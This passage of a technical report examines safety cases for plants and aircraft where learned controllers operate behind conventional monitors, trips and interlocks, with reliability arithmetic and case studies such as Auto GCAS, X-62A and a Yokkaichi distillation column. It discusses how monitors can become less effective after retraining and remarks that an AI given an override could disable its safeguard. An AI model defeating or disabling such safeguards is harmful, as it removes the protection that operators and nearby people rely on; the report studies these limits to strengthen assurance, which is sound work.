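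Winther and Fredriksen say that safety "will be as before" when engineers add AI above an independent safety function. This is true only if the demands on that function also stay as before. Suppose the old controller and the rest of the plant caused one demand every ten years. If the AI raises this to ten a year, accidents from hidden faults become 19 times as frequent, and accidents from the design flaw become 100 times as frequent.

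In their design, the monitor and the old controller limit demands on the trip. In the earlier example, the pair handled 49 out of 50 weekly rises to 190 °C, so the trip faced about one demand a year. At that rate, accidents from hidden faults are still more than seven times as frequent as before the upgrade. To get back to one demand in ten years, the pair may miss at most one rise in 520. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,560 realistic test rises without a miss, compared with 150 for the weaker claim of one miss in 50. An automated test rig could run that many, but the owner has to plan for it.

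An operating rule can limit demands on the trip without any tests of the network. If the owner permanently retires the network after the first trip it causes, the network places at most one demand on the trip in the plant's life. With monthly tests, the average chance that the trip has a hidden fault at that moment is about 0.00008. Spread over 30 years, this adds about three accidents per million years. The limit of one demand has to apply to the plant, not to each version of the network. If the owner retrains the network every month and each version may cause one trip, the limit over 30 years rises to 360 demands.

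The rule protects less well against a design flaw, because the network's single demand might be of a kind that the trip cannot handle. The fraction *q* describes the demands the old controller caused, and nobody knows whether the network's demands will resemble them. Engineers therefore need a claim about the safeguard's design that does not depend on the mix of demands.

### A safeguard that is "possibly perfect"

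Littlewood and Rushby provide such a claim. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it had to meet a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler. An assessor might be willing to say that such a system probably contains no dangerous design fault.

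Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail dangerously, however long it operates. Since nobody can be certain of this, they call the channel "possibly perfect" and give it a probability of imperfection. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
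2. A perfect channel never fails, so the complex channel must fail and the simple channel must be imperfect.
3. Imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel, the same on every demand. For given values of *p*_A and *p*_B, it therefore carries no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular demand.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

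The result is an upper bound because it rests on the worst-case assumption that an imperfect channel fails every time the complex channel does.

Engineers cannot multiply two ordinary failure rates this way, because a thick batch makes both the network and the trip more likely to fail. The thickness of the batch does not affect whether the trip's design contains a flaw.

#### What credit for the AI is worth

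Littlewood and Rushby extend the result to a complex system with a simple monitor, which is the arrangement in the steam-heated reactor. Suppose the network would overheat one batch in 1,000 if nothing intervened, and the engineers put the probability that the monitor and fallback contain a dangerous design flaw at 0.01. Ignoring hardware faults, the chance of an accident in any one batch is at most

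0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

If the safety case takes no credit for the network, it must assume that every batch would overheat. The limit is then 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, a thousand times higher.

The credit requires evidence, and about 3,000 representative batches without dangerous behaviour would support the figure of 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. The engineers could collect these batches while the old controller runs the plant. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates such a figure for learned classifiers by combining information about how often different inputs occur in operation with tests of whether small changes to an input alter the network's output.

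Over the life of the plant, the credit is worth much less than a factor of 1,000. If the safeguard has no design flaw, it will handle any number of dangerous batches. The chance that a design flaw ever causes an accident is therefore at most 0.01, even if the network misbehaves in every batch. With credit for the network, the limit over *n* batches is

0.01 × (1 − 0.999^*n*).

This gives about 0.001 after 100 batches, 0.006 after 1,000 and 0.0099 after 5,000. A plant that makes thousands of batches gains little from the credit unless the network's rate is much lower than one dangerous batch in 1,000. Reducing the 0.01 lowers the risk however many batches the plant makes.

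#### Shared causes and doubtful numbers

The multiplication covers only flaws in a single part. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for everything the parts share, such as a misunderstood requirement, which makes the limit roughly *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B. They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for *C*, which raises the total in the example to 0.00002. British assessors often refuse to accept a failure probability below about 0.0001 or 0.00001 for any system, however good the evidence. Beyond that point, improving the network or the monitor further hardly changes the result.

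An Airbus A340 incident in February 2005 shows why the shared term matters. Two of the aircraft's engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel system could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a fuel computer was healthy, and this mistake affected both the fuel system and its warning.

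The value of *p*_B is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for simple software that engineers have analysed and formally verified, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. In *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, Rushby suggests 0.001 for a monitor that engineers have proved correct with automated tools. He attributes most of the remaining doubt to a possible error in the formal statement of the requirement. The claim is also fragile, because a single test failure proves that the monitor is imperfect. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose chance of failure is practically zero.

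Engineers who are unsure of both *p*_A and *p*_B can multiply the claims and add the doubts, a rule that Littlewood and Rushby cite from related work. If they are 95 per cent confident that *p*_A is below 0.001 and 90 per cent confident that *p*_B is below 0.01, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the product is below 0.00001.

A monitor can work exactly as specified and still enforce the wrong rule. In May 1997, pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The aircraft's monitoring treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as physically implausible, so it assumed the data bus was faulty and reset it, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Proving that the monitor met its specification would not have helped, because the specification itself was wrong. The reactor's input check,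 which flags a temperature that jumps by 30 °C in a second, could similarly flag a correct reading if a runaway reaction ever produced such a jump.

Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk of unnecessary interventions by the monitor separately. If an unnecessary intervention only warns the pilots, engineers need only a modest claim about the monitor. If it can cause an accident, they may need to show that the monitor's probability of imperfection is as low as one in a million, or have strong test evidence that it seldom intervenes wrongly.

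### Conservative Bayesian inference

The probability that a safeguard is imperfect should fall as it passes more tests. Bayesian inference can calculate by how much, but engineers normally have to specify how likely they thought every possible failure rate was before the tests, such as one in 100 or one in 1,000. Few engineers have such detailed beliefs, and inventing them can make the result too optimistic.

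Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that the engineers can defend, and it gives the worst result consistent with them. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* applies this method to a pair of software channels, both before any operation and after a number of demands without a failure.

Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent confident that the reactor's safeguard is perfect and make no other claim. If it is imperfect, it fails on an unknown fraction *q* of demands. After *n* demands without a failure, the chance that it fails on the next one is

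0.1 × *q* × (1 − *q*)^*n* / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)^*n*].

The method finds the value of *q* that makes this largest, which is about one in 1,000 after 1,000 demands. A much higher failure rate would probably have caused a failure by now, and a much lower one would make failure on the next demand less likely. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most about 0.00004.

The result depends heavily on the initial confidence. With 50 per cent instead of 90, the limit is about 0.0003. With no initial confidence in the safeguard, the method gives no useful limit, because an assessor who was already certain that the safeguard was bad would have to attribute the clean record to luck. Conservative inference thus protects against invented details but cannot replace an argument from the safeguard's design. The safeguard's record also has to come mostly from tests, since a safeguard that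 faces one demand a year would need 1,000 years of operation to face 1,000 demands.

### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping uses a system's safe operation so far to justify a further period of operation. The owner starts with a small trial and extends it in stages as long as nothing goes wrong. Winther and Fredriksen mention bootstrapping as a partial remedy for the limits of testing, citing a 2021 paper by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, but they still expect statistical methods to have limited value.

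With the same 90 per cent confidence, the chance that a design flaw will ever cause an accident is at most 10 per cent before the first batch. If the reactor then makes 100 batches without an accident, the worst-case calculation limits the chance of an accident to 0.4 per cent over the next ten batches and 2.6 per cent over the next 100. If those 100 are also free of accidents, the limit for the next 200 is again 2.6 per cent, so each stage can be twice as long as the one before without raising this limit.

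A risk of 2.6 per cent is far too high for a vessel that could kill someone. The early stages therefore need extra protection, such as very small batches in a room that nobody may enter. However, a record from small batches may be weak evidence about large ones. The calculation assumes that the next stage resembles the previous ones, but owners usually run trials in stages so that they can move on to harder conditions.

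One can also object on ethical grounds that an accident-free start is partly luck, and that the people near the early systems bear the risk while the owner collects the evidence. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, warned that dangerous surprises on the road may be individually rare but so numerous that fixing each failure after it happens never makes a car safe enough. The worst-case calculation already allows for rare flaws that have not yet appeared, but not for an initial confidence that was too high. The prospect of endless surprises is a good reason to lower that confidence. An initial confidence of 90 per cent might be defensible for the reactor, whose hazards are few and well understood, but it would be much harder to defend for a car in city traffic.

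Conservative inference and bootstrapping both usually treat each demand or batch as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that this rarely suits learned components, whose performance depends strongly on the situation. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keep a separate record for each. In the simplest version of their measure, the remaining uncertainty after *r* observations is 2 / (*r* + 2). If 1,000 clean batches include only ten thick ones, the uncertainty is 0.2 per cent for the whole record but 17 per cent for thick batches. An overall risk estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a new recipe that makes half the batches thick changes the estimate even if the network stays the same.

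### What an update leaves valid

In a safety case such as the reactor's, updating the network affects numbers that came from observing a particular network, but not claims that engineers established by assuming the worst possible commands.

| Claim or number | After an update to the network |
|---|---|
| The peak temperature after a trip from full power | Still valid |
| The network has no means of impairing the trip | Still valid if its connections and permissions are unchanged |
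| The probability that the safeguard's design is imperfect | Still valid if the safeguard is unchanged |
| The trip's rate of hidden faults | Still valid unless demands cause wear or operating conditions change |
| The number of demands a year | Needs new evidence |
| The share of temperature rises that the monitor and old controller stop | Needs new evidence unless they stop every possible rise |
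| The network's own failure probability | Needs new evidence |
| A bootstrapped record of safe batches | Does not carry over without a further argument |

Online learning makes the lower half of the table much harder to maintain, because the network changes before it can build up a record. The owner could let a copy learn while a fixed version runs the plant, and switch to the copy only after a trial. If the network in control keeps learning, the safety case has to rely on the upper half of the table and on limits that hold for any network, such as the rule that retires it after one trip.

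### Retraining can make a monitor less effective

The share of dangerous situations that a monitor stops depends on which dangerous situations the AI creates, as *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) shows. If training removes the ones that the monitor handles well, the remaining ones will be harder for it. Measuring the monitor once, measuring each new version of the AI separately and multiplying the results can therefore give the wrong accident risk.

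The researchers trained a neural network to drive in a simulator and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor had its own lidar and used conventional software to trigger emergency braking. Each version attempted 2,400 trips without the monitor, in four levels of traffic. They then replayed each trip that ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. The following results compare an earlier and a later version, both in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

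| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later version crashed 26 per cent less often than the earlier one when neither had the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both did. Averaged over all levels of traffic, the later version with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that the monitor was as effective as it had been with the earlier version would have predicted 0.107.

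Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their networks were immature, crashing every few kilometres, and came from only one course of training. The replay method also excluded crashes that unnecessary braking might cause. The monitor made every version safer, and the last version with its monitor was safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the network and monitor together after every change, which is far more work than assessing them separately.

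The same effect could occur in the reactor. Suppose the network causes 52 rises to 190 °C a year. Fifty are slow, and the monitor and old controller stop all of them. Two are fast, and the pair stops only one, so the trip faces one demand a year. Retraining then eliminates the slow rises but doubles the fast ones to four. Total rises fall from 52 a year to four, but the trip now faces two demands a year instead of one. An engineer who still assumed that the pair missed only one rise in 52 would expect one demand in 13 years.

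The effect occurs only if the monitor and fallback fail in some of the situations the AI can create. If they can recover from every situation the AI could create, retraining it cannot lead to one they miss. Strong evidence that they can do this therefore saves work at every later update.

Later research has not settled how training affects monitors, but *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers suitable measures because it scores a monitor together with the function it guards. Safety gain is the improvement over the function alone, residual hazard is the danger that remains despite the monitor, and availability cost is the useful operation that the monitor prevents. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to camera-based aircraft landing. Combining different types of monitor gave nearly the sum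 of their separate gains, but each additional monitor also reduced availability.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends retraining the AI on data the monitor flagged as unsafe, to improve safety in the long run. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether such training would make the monitor even less effective. It might, because the flagged data include only situations the monitor already detects. The same concern applies to training the reactor's network with a penalty for every handover. It would be sensible to also train on situations the monitor missed, which engineers can find in trip records and simulations.

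### Safety performance indicators and dynamic safety cases

Accidents are too rare to show whether an update has made the reactor more dangerous. A safety performance indicator is a quantity that engineers measure during operation. If it crosses a set limit, a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. The reactor with the trip might have the following indicators.

| Indicator | Claim it checks | Result that prompts a review |
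|---|---|---|
| Rises to 190 °C | The network causes about one a week | More than ten in a month |
| Trips | The trip faces at most one demand in ten years | Any trip |
| Peak temperature after a trip | The trip keeps the peak well below 220 °C | More than 214 °C |
| Delay of the trip's sensor | The delay is at most 12 seconds | More than 9 seconds |
| Faults found in tests of the trip | One hidden fault in 500 years | Any fault |

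Counting trips can quickly show that demands are much more frequent than claimed, but confirming the claimed rate takes far longer. If the claimed rate of one demand in ten years is correct, the chance of two or more in a year is only about 0.5 per cent, so two trips in a year would be strong evidence against the claim. A year without trips is much weaker evidence for it because, at 95 per cent confidence, the rate could still be as high as three a year. Confirming one demand in ten years at the same confidence would take 30 years without a trip.

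Near misses provide information sooner. A rise that the old controller stops at 198 °C causes no demand on the trip, but it shows how close the network came to causing one. Engineers should record the number of rises, how fast the temperature was rising in each, and how thick the batch was. In the retraining example, the total number of rises fell from 52 to four while the number of fast ones doubled, so the total alone would have looked like an improvement.

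A safety case written before operation relies on predictions. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* points out that some may be wrong from the start, while others become wrong as conditions change. A dynamic safety case links its claims to data from operation, so that engineers can update the numbers and see which claims still hold. Dong and colleagues suggest continuously re-estimating the main parameters of their reliability model for the same purpose. In a safety case that gives the AI no credit, the parameters to update are the demand rate and the condition of the safeguard.

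Suppose the reactor's engineers predicted one demand in ten years and chose monthly tests of the trip. Hidden faults would then cause about 0.000008 accidents a year, within the goal of 0.00001. During the first three years with the network, however, the trip acts twice. If demands continue at that rate, the accident rate rises to about 0.00005 a year and the claim no longer holds. Weekly tests would reduce it to about 0.000013, which is still too high. The engineers have to make demands less frequent, for example by filtering the network's commands, and run the plant with the old controller until they have shown that the filter works.

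The old controller's long record is weak evidence of how often the network will overheat the reactor, but combining it with the two trips would make the average look better. A dynamic safety case therefore needs rules, fixed in advance, about which data count towards which claim and what happens when an indicator passes its limit. Without such rules, the owner could keep adjusting the calculation until the result allowed the plant to continue operating.

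## What have systems built this way documented?

The invented reactor has all the evidence its argument needs, but real projects publish far less. Engineers have described at least four kinds of system in enough detail to compare them: ground collision avoidance on fighter jets, a learned taxiing system, learned controllers on test aircraft, and a learned controller in a chemical plant. None appears to have a complete public safety case, though the taxiing system's developers have shown an outline of one.

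### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s out of dives, has the longest operating record of the four. It contains no AI, and the unassured part is the pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that hard manoeuvres can disorient pilots or make them lose consciousness. An unconscious pilot may move the controls in any way or not at all, so the safeguard has to work whatever the pilot does.

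The system monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. When it predicts a collision, it levels the wings and pulls up. Skoog's NASA presentation, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, outlines the logic: predict the possible escape paths, predict the threat, determine whether the aircraft needs to evade it, evade, and notify the pilot.

Some illustrative numbers show how late the recovery can start. Suppose an F-16 dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so that it loses 100 metres of height each second. Rolling upright takes one second and costs 100 metres. The aircraft then curves upwards at 40 metres per second squared, along an arc with a radius of 200² / 40 = 1,000 metres, and loses another

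1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 134 metres.

The recovery must therefore start at least 234 metres above the ground. The designers required it to start within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment, which in this dive means below 384 metres. If the system's figure for the terrain height is 30 metres too low, the margin shrinks by 0.3 seconds.

Besides starting late, the system guards against unwanted interventions by letting the pilot override it, according to Defence Blog. This makes sense for a pilot, who may know something the system does not. A safety case for an AI component could not include the same override for the AI, because the AI could then use it to disable its safeguard.

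*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives what seems to be the latest official count, with 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. An earlier AFRL article gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. One survivor was a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in a training manoeuvre. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the system detected the imminent crash, took over and rolled the aircraft upright.

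AFRL also states that three quarters of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. The 11 saves are too few to establish that percentage. Even with no failures, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the system works in at least 76 per cent of cases. Showing 98 per cent would take about 150 successes in a row. A count of saves also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary recoveries, and no official figures for either seem to be public. Still, the saves happened in real emergencies during normal service, and there is no such evidence for the other systems here.

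### Learned taxiing at Collins Aerospace

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, built a safeguard around a neural network that guides an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers based on that estimate. The company demonstrated the safeguard on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, with funding from the US military research agency DARPA.

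*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes two deliberately bad networks. Engineers trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The safeguard, which had four monitors, had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it more than necessary.

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
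|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the GPS velocity to estimate the distance from the centreline | Normally |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the above is available |
| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft resume after slowing or halting |

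Adding up velocities also adds up their errors. An error of 0.05 metres per second grows to 3 metres in a minute, so the system corrects the GPS estimate with the computer vision estimate. A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt.

Slowing down is often enough. An aircraft rolling at 10 metres per second, 5 degrees off its heading, and braking at 2 metres per second squared would need 25 metres to stop and would drift 2.2 metres sideways on the way. At half the speed, it would need about 6 metres and drift half a metre. Slowing down also gives the network more time to correct its estimate, so the aircraft may not have to stop on a runway that another aircraft needs for landing.

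#### Contracts and a generated assurance case

The team described the system in AADL, a language for modelling a system's components and connections. Each component has a contract listing what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. For example, the contingency manager might assume that the position estimate is within one metre of the truth and that the brakes work, and guarantee that the aircraft stops before its wheels reach the edge. The AGREE tool checks whether the contracts fit together. The team generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both meet those specifications.

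Another tool, Resolute, builds the assurance case from the same model. In the outline Cofer shows, the argument rests on the run-time assurance architecture, the diversity of the monitors, the proofs for the selector and contingency manager, and the choice of actions that minimise stopping. It does not rely on a claim that the network is accurate. A case generated this way is easier to keep consistent with the design, because removing a monitor from the model also removes support for the claim that depends on it. But the tools analyse only the model, so every contract can still pass even if the real GPS is sometimes wrong by four metres.

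The monitors intervened with both bad networks and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no error figures or number of runs, so the demonstration shows that the safeguard can work but not how often it does.

Cofer also questions more generally whether engineers can find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing they probably can, because a runway's position is in a database and GPS can locate the aircraft on it. But an aircraft that can be located that well could also steer by GPS. The network is most useful when GPS is poor, which is also when the safeguard is weakest. If the computer vision monitor uses the same camera as the network, an insect on the lens could mislead both while GPS is poor, leaving only the inertial monitor, whose errors grow with time.

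#### Later work on centreline tracking

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), by researchers at NASA and Boeing, examines the case of a blocked lens. It describes a monitor that checks how signals change over time. For example, the monitor tolerates a brief heading error of more than 10 degrees but raises an alarm if the error lasts longer than 10 seconds. The fallback could be simple dead reckoning, or stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

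The monitor's limits were chosen by running the taxiing system in a flight simulator from many starting positions and headings. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within a very large limit. Runs that started left of the centreline did much better than those that started right of it. These results are useful for finding weaknesses in the network, but they are a poor basis for setting the safe limit, which depends on the width of the runway and of the aircraft's landing gear. If the network often exceeds that limit, the monitor should intervene more often and the limit should stay the same.

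*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) adds a second neural network. One network had a small bias on one side of the centreline, while the other did better there but made large errors further out on the opposite side. If the active network performs badly, the monitor can switch to the other when earlier analysis suggests it will perform adequately, and otherwise to an assured fallback. Switching networks may allow a run to continue, but a safety case should take no credit for it, because the evidence for the second network's performance is statistical and concerns an AI component. This work, too, used only a simulator. Each run took about three minutes, so even the 3,000 failure-free runs needed to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have taken 150 hours.

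### Learned controllers in the air

#### Dogfights in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA let learned controllers fly it, and in September 2023 one of these controllers flew it in a practice dogfight against a human pilot.

According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the main safeguard is a set of "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The trips date from the late 1990s, and the engineers left them unchanged when they added machine-learning hardware and software. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called the controllers "completely unproven robots" but said every test was "low risk", meaning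 no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

The programme shows why such an argument is attractive for research. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Test results for any one version of the controller would soon have been out of date, but evidence about the trips could remain valid throughout, as long as none of the changes affected them. DARPA (2023) reported that the early flights had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulations.

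The safety pilots could also disengage the AI themselves. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The Air Force appears not to have published a count of how often the automatic trips acted, and without one, outsiders cannot estimate the demand rate.

Limits on how one aircraft flies also do not keep it away from another. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot very little time. The crews sensibly built up experience with defensive manoeuvres before moving to nose-to-nose engagements, but a safety case would still need a separate branch for collision avoidance, and none seems to be public.

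#### A filter that blends commands

In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues tested a much gentler safeguard on the same aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, continually simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, a level 180-degree turn. Let *h* be the smallest margin to any limit during the simulated manoeuvre, which also has to end with the turn completed. The command that reaches the aircraft is

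*u* = (1 − λ) *u*_pilot + λ *u*_backup, with λ = e^(−β*h*).

The constant β sets how early the backup gains influence. λ is almost zero far from every limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the backup has full control. For example, the pilot might command a roll towards a forbidden area at 60 degrees a second while the backup commands a roll away at 20. The aircraft then still rolls towards the area at 20 degrees a second when λ is 0.5, but rolls away at 12 when λ is 0.9.

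Like the weighted version of Simplex, the mixture needs its own evidence. Singletary and colleagues prove that it keeps the aircraft safe, because it becomes entirely fallback control before the aircraft can leave the safe region. The proof applies to a simplified model of the aircraft as a point, with no wind or angle of attack.

The real aircraft completed all 14 tests in five flights while a human pilot tried to break the limits:

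- It stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet.
- It stayed out of the forbidden airspace, even while the pilot tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds.
- In the tests of acceleration limits, the allowed range was 0.2 to 4 g, and the measured load overshot it by fractions of a g.

The overshoots occurred because Guardrails limited the commanded load rather than the actual load, on the assumption that the aircraft would follow the command after a simple delay. The real response was more complicated, and Singletary and colleagues suggest a wider margin or a better model. They write that Guardrails satisfied the limits in all tests, which is true for altitude and airspace but overstates the result for acceleration. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the system began to intervene farther from the floor than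 necessary.

A hostile pilot is a good test of the safeguard but not a complete test for AI, because a neural network can reverse its commands many times a second, much faster than a pilot can. There were also only 14 tests. Even if these had been independent trials of one kind, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the safeguard fails less than about one time in five. Because they covered several combinations of limits, the safety argument relies mostly on the model. The setting was well chosen, though, because the floor was far above the ground, so the team could try to provoke failures that would have hurt nobody.

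#### Collision avoidance with a neural network

Collins Aerospace later flew a system in which a neural network plans how to avoid other aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents the design, in which a conventional planner also makes its own plan for each encounter. The safeguard predicts the other aircraft's path and where each plan would take its own aircraft, assesses whether the two would stay far enough apart, and then selects one of the plans.

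The team tested various encounters, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. They also used formal verification, which showed that the network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, as intended, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The conventional planner and the selector are there to handle such flaws, and this one gave the team a specific case to guard against.

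*Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, the abstract of a talk by Cofer, claims that run-time assurance techniques "guarantee" the absence of unintended behaviour. This claim is stronger than the published evidence, which doesn't include the number of encounters or the closest distances between aircraft. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the other aircraft moves. In the published diagrams, the network and the safeguard both detect the other aircraft through its radio broadcasts, so neither can detect an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position. This is another instance of the shared world model problem.

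Some researchers have published safety arguments without flight results. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control (2022)* contains a hazard analysis for a test of two aircraft in formation, in which a filter on the network's commands prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence. A safety pilot would watch and be ready to take over. The plan includes tests in which a scripted controller replaces the network to challenge the safeguard directly. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) applies assurance arguments to a network behind this kind of filter, with US military airworthiness criteria in mind. Together, the two papers come closer to a safety case than anything public about the X-62A dogfights, but they still need results to support them.

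### A chemical plant in Yokkaichi

The closest real counterpart to the reactor is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not achieved this. ENEOS and Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, had a controller trained by reinforcement learning adjust the valves instead. It learned by trial and error on a simulator of the plant.

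Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that for six months the AI only recommended valve settings, and operators entered those they accepted. It then controlled the valves directly for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced the AI's formal adoption after it had controlled the valves for almost a year. It has now run for more than four years. Steam use was about 40 per cent lower than under manual control.

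Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited what the AI could command. The control system's alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which act automatically when a process leaves its permitted range. Operators could also stop the AI and return to conventional control.

The operators may be a slower layer than this suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators who ask for permission first would be little help in a fast emergency, so any strong safety claim would have to rest on the interlocks.

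The companies have published much more about how well the AI works than about how the interlocks protect the plant. If conditions stayed comparable, 840 hours without a takeover would give 95 per cent confidence that takeovers happen less than once every 280 hours. Four years (at most about 35,000 hours) without problems caused by the AI would lower that limit to about once every 16 months. This is a respectable record for a controller, but a safety claim about the AI alone would need a rate several orders of magnitude lower. Plant staff nonetheless rate the AI's reliability at 100 per cent.

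The hours may not all belong to one controller. According to Yokogawa's account, a new version started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. But in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president says that the same model stayed in use after a shutdown in which the plant was modified. These may be different shutdowns. For a safety case that takes no credit for the AI, a change of controller would matter mainly for its effect on the number of demands on the interlocks.

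The vice president also says that the companies checked the model against Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability. Two of the people who started the project, one from each company, had sat on the committee that drew up guidelines of this kind, so they knew the subject well, but the check was not an independent review. No safety case for the column seems to be public. The published accounts also omit a hazard analysis, the integrity levels of the interlocks, how often the interlocks have acted, and whether they share valves and sensors with the AI. The plant may well have all of this on file, since its interlocks predate the AI.

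### Where the evidence was strong

| Link in the argument | Best published evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard detects danger | Auto GCAS saves in normal service | How many dangers it missed |
| The fallback recovers in time | Guardrails flights with a hostile pilot | Wind, rapid commands and other conditions outside the tests |
| The safeguard's logic is correct | Collins's proofs and contracts for taxiing | Whether the real sensors and brakes meet the contracts |
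| The AI cannot disable the safeguard | X-62A trips that engineers left unchanged, and existing interlocks at Yokkaichi | Which sensors, valves, computers and permissions they share with the AI |
| Demands on the safeguard are rare | Four years of operation at Yokkaichi | How often alarms and interlocks acted |
| Unnecessary interventions are tolerable | Pilot trials for Auto GCAS | The rate in normal service |

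No single system has strong evidence in every row, and evidence from one system cannot fill gaps in another's. The Auto GCAS saves, for example, are not evidence about the interlocks in Yokkaichi.

The row about disabling the safeguard has the least evidence, which is odd because it is among the easiest to fill. If ENEOS published a dependent-failure analysis of the AI and the interlocks, it would be more useful for judging the safety of the AI-controlled column than another year without a problem.

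## What do standards and regulators ask for?

The owner of a dangerous system usually has to convince someone outside the project that it is safe, even if the safety case is never published. Most of the rules for doing this predate learned components. They generally allow an unassured AI component if conventional equipment meets the whole safety requirement, but the exact conditions and who decides whether the owner has met them vary by sector.

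| Sector | May the AI stay unassured? | What must the owner or maker document? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
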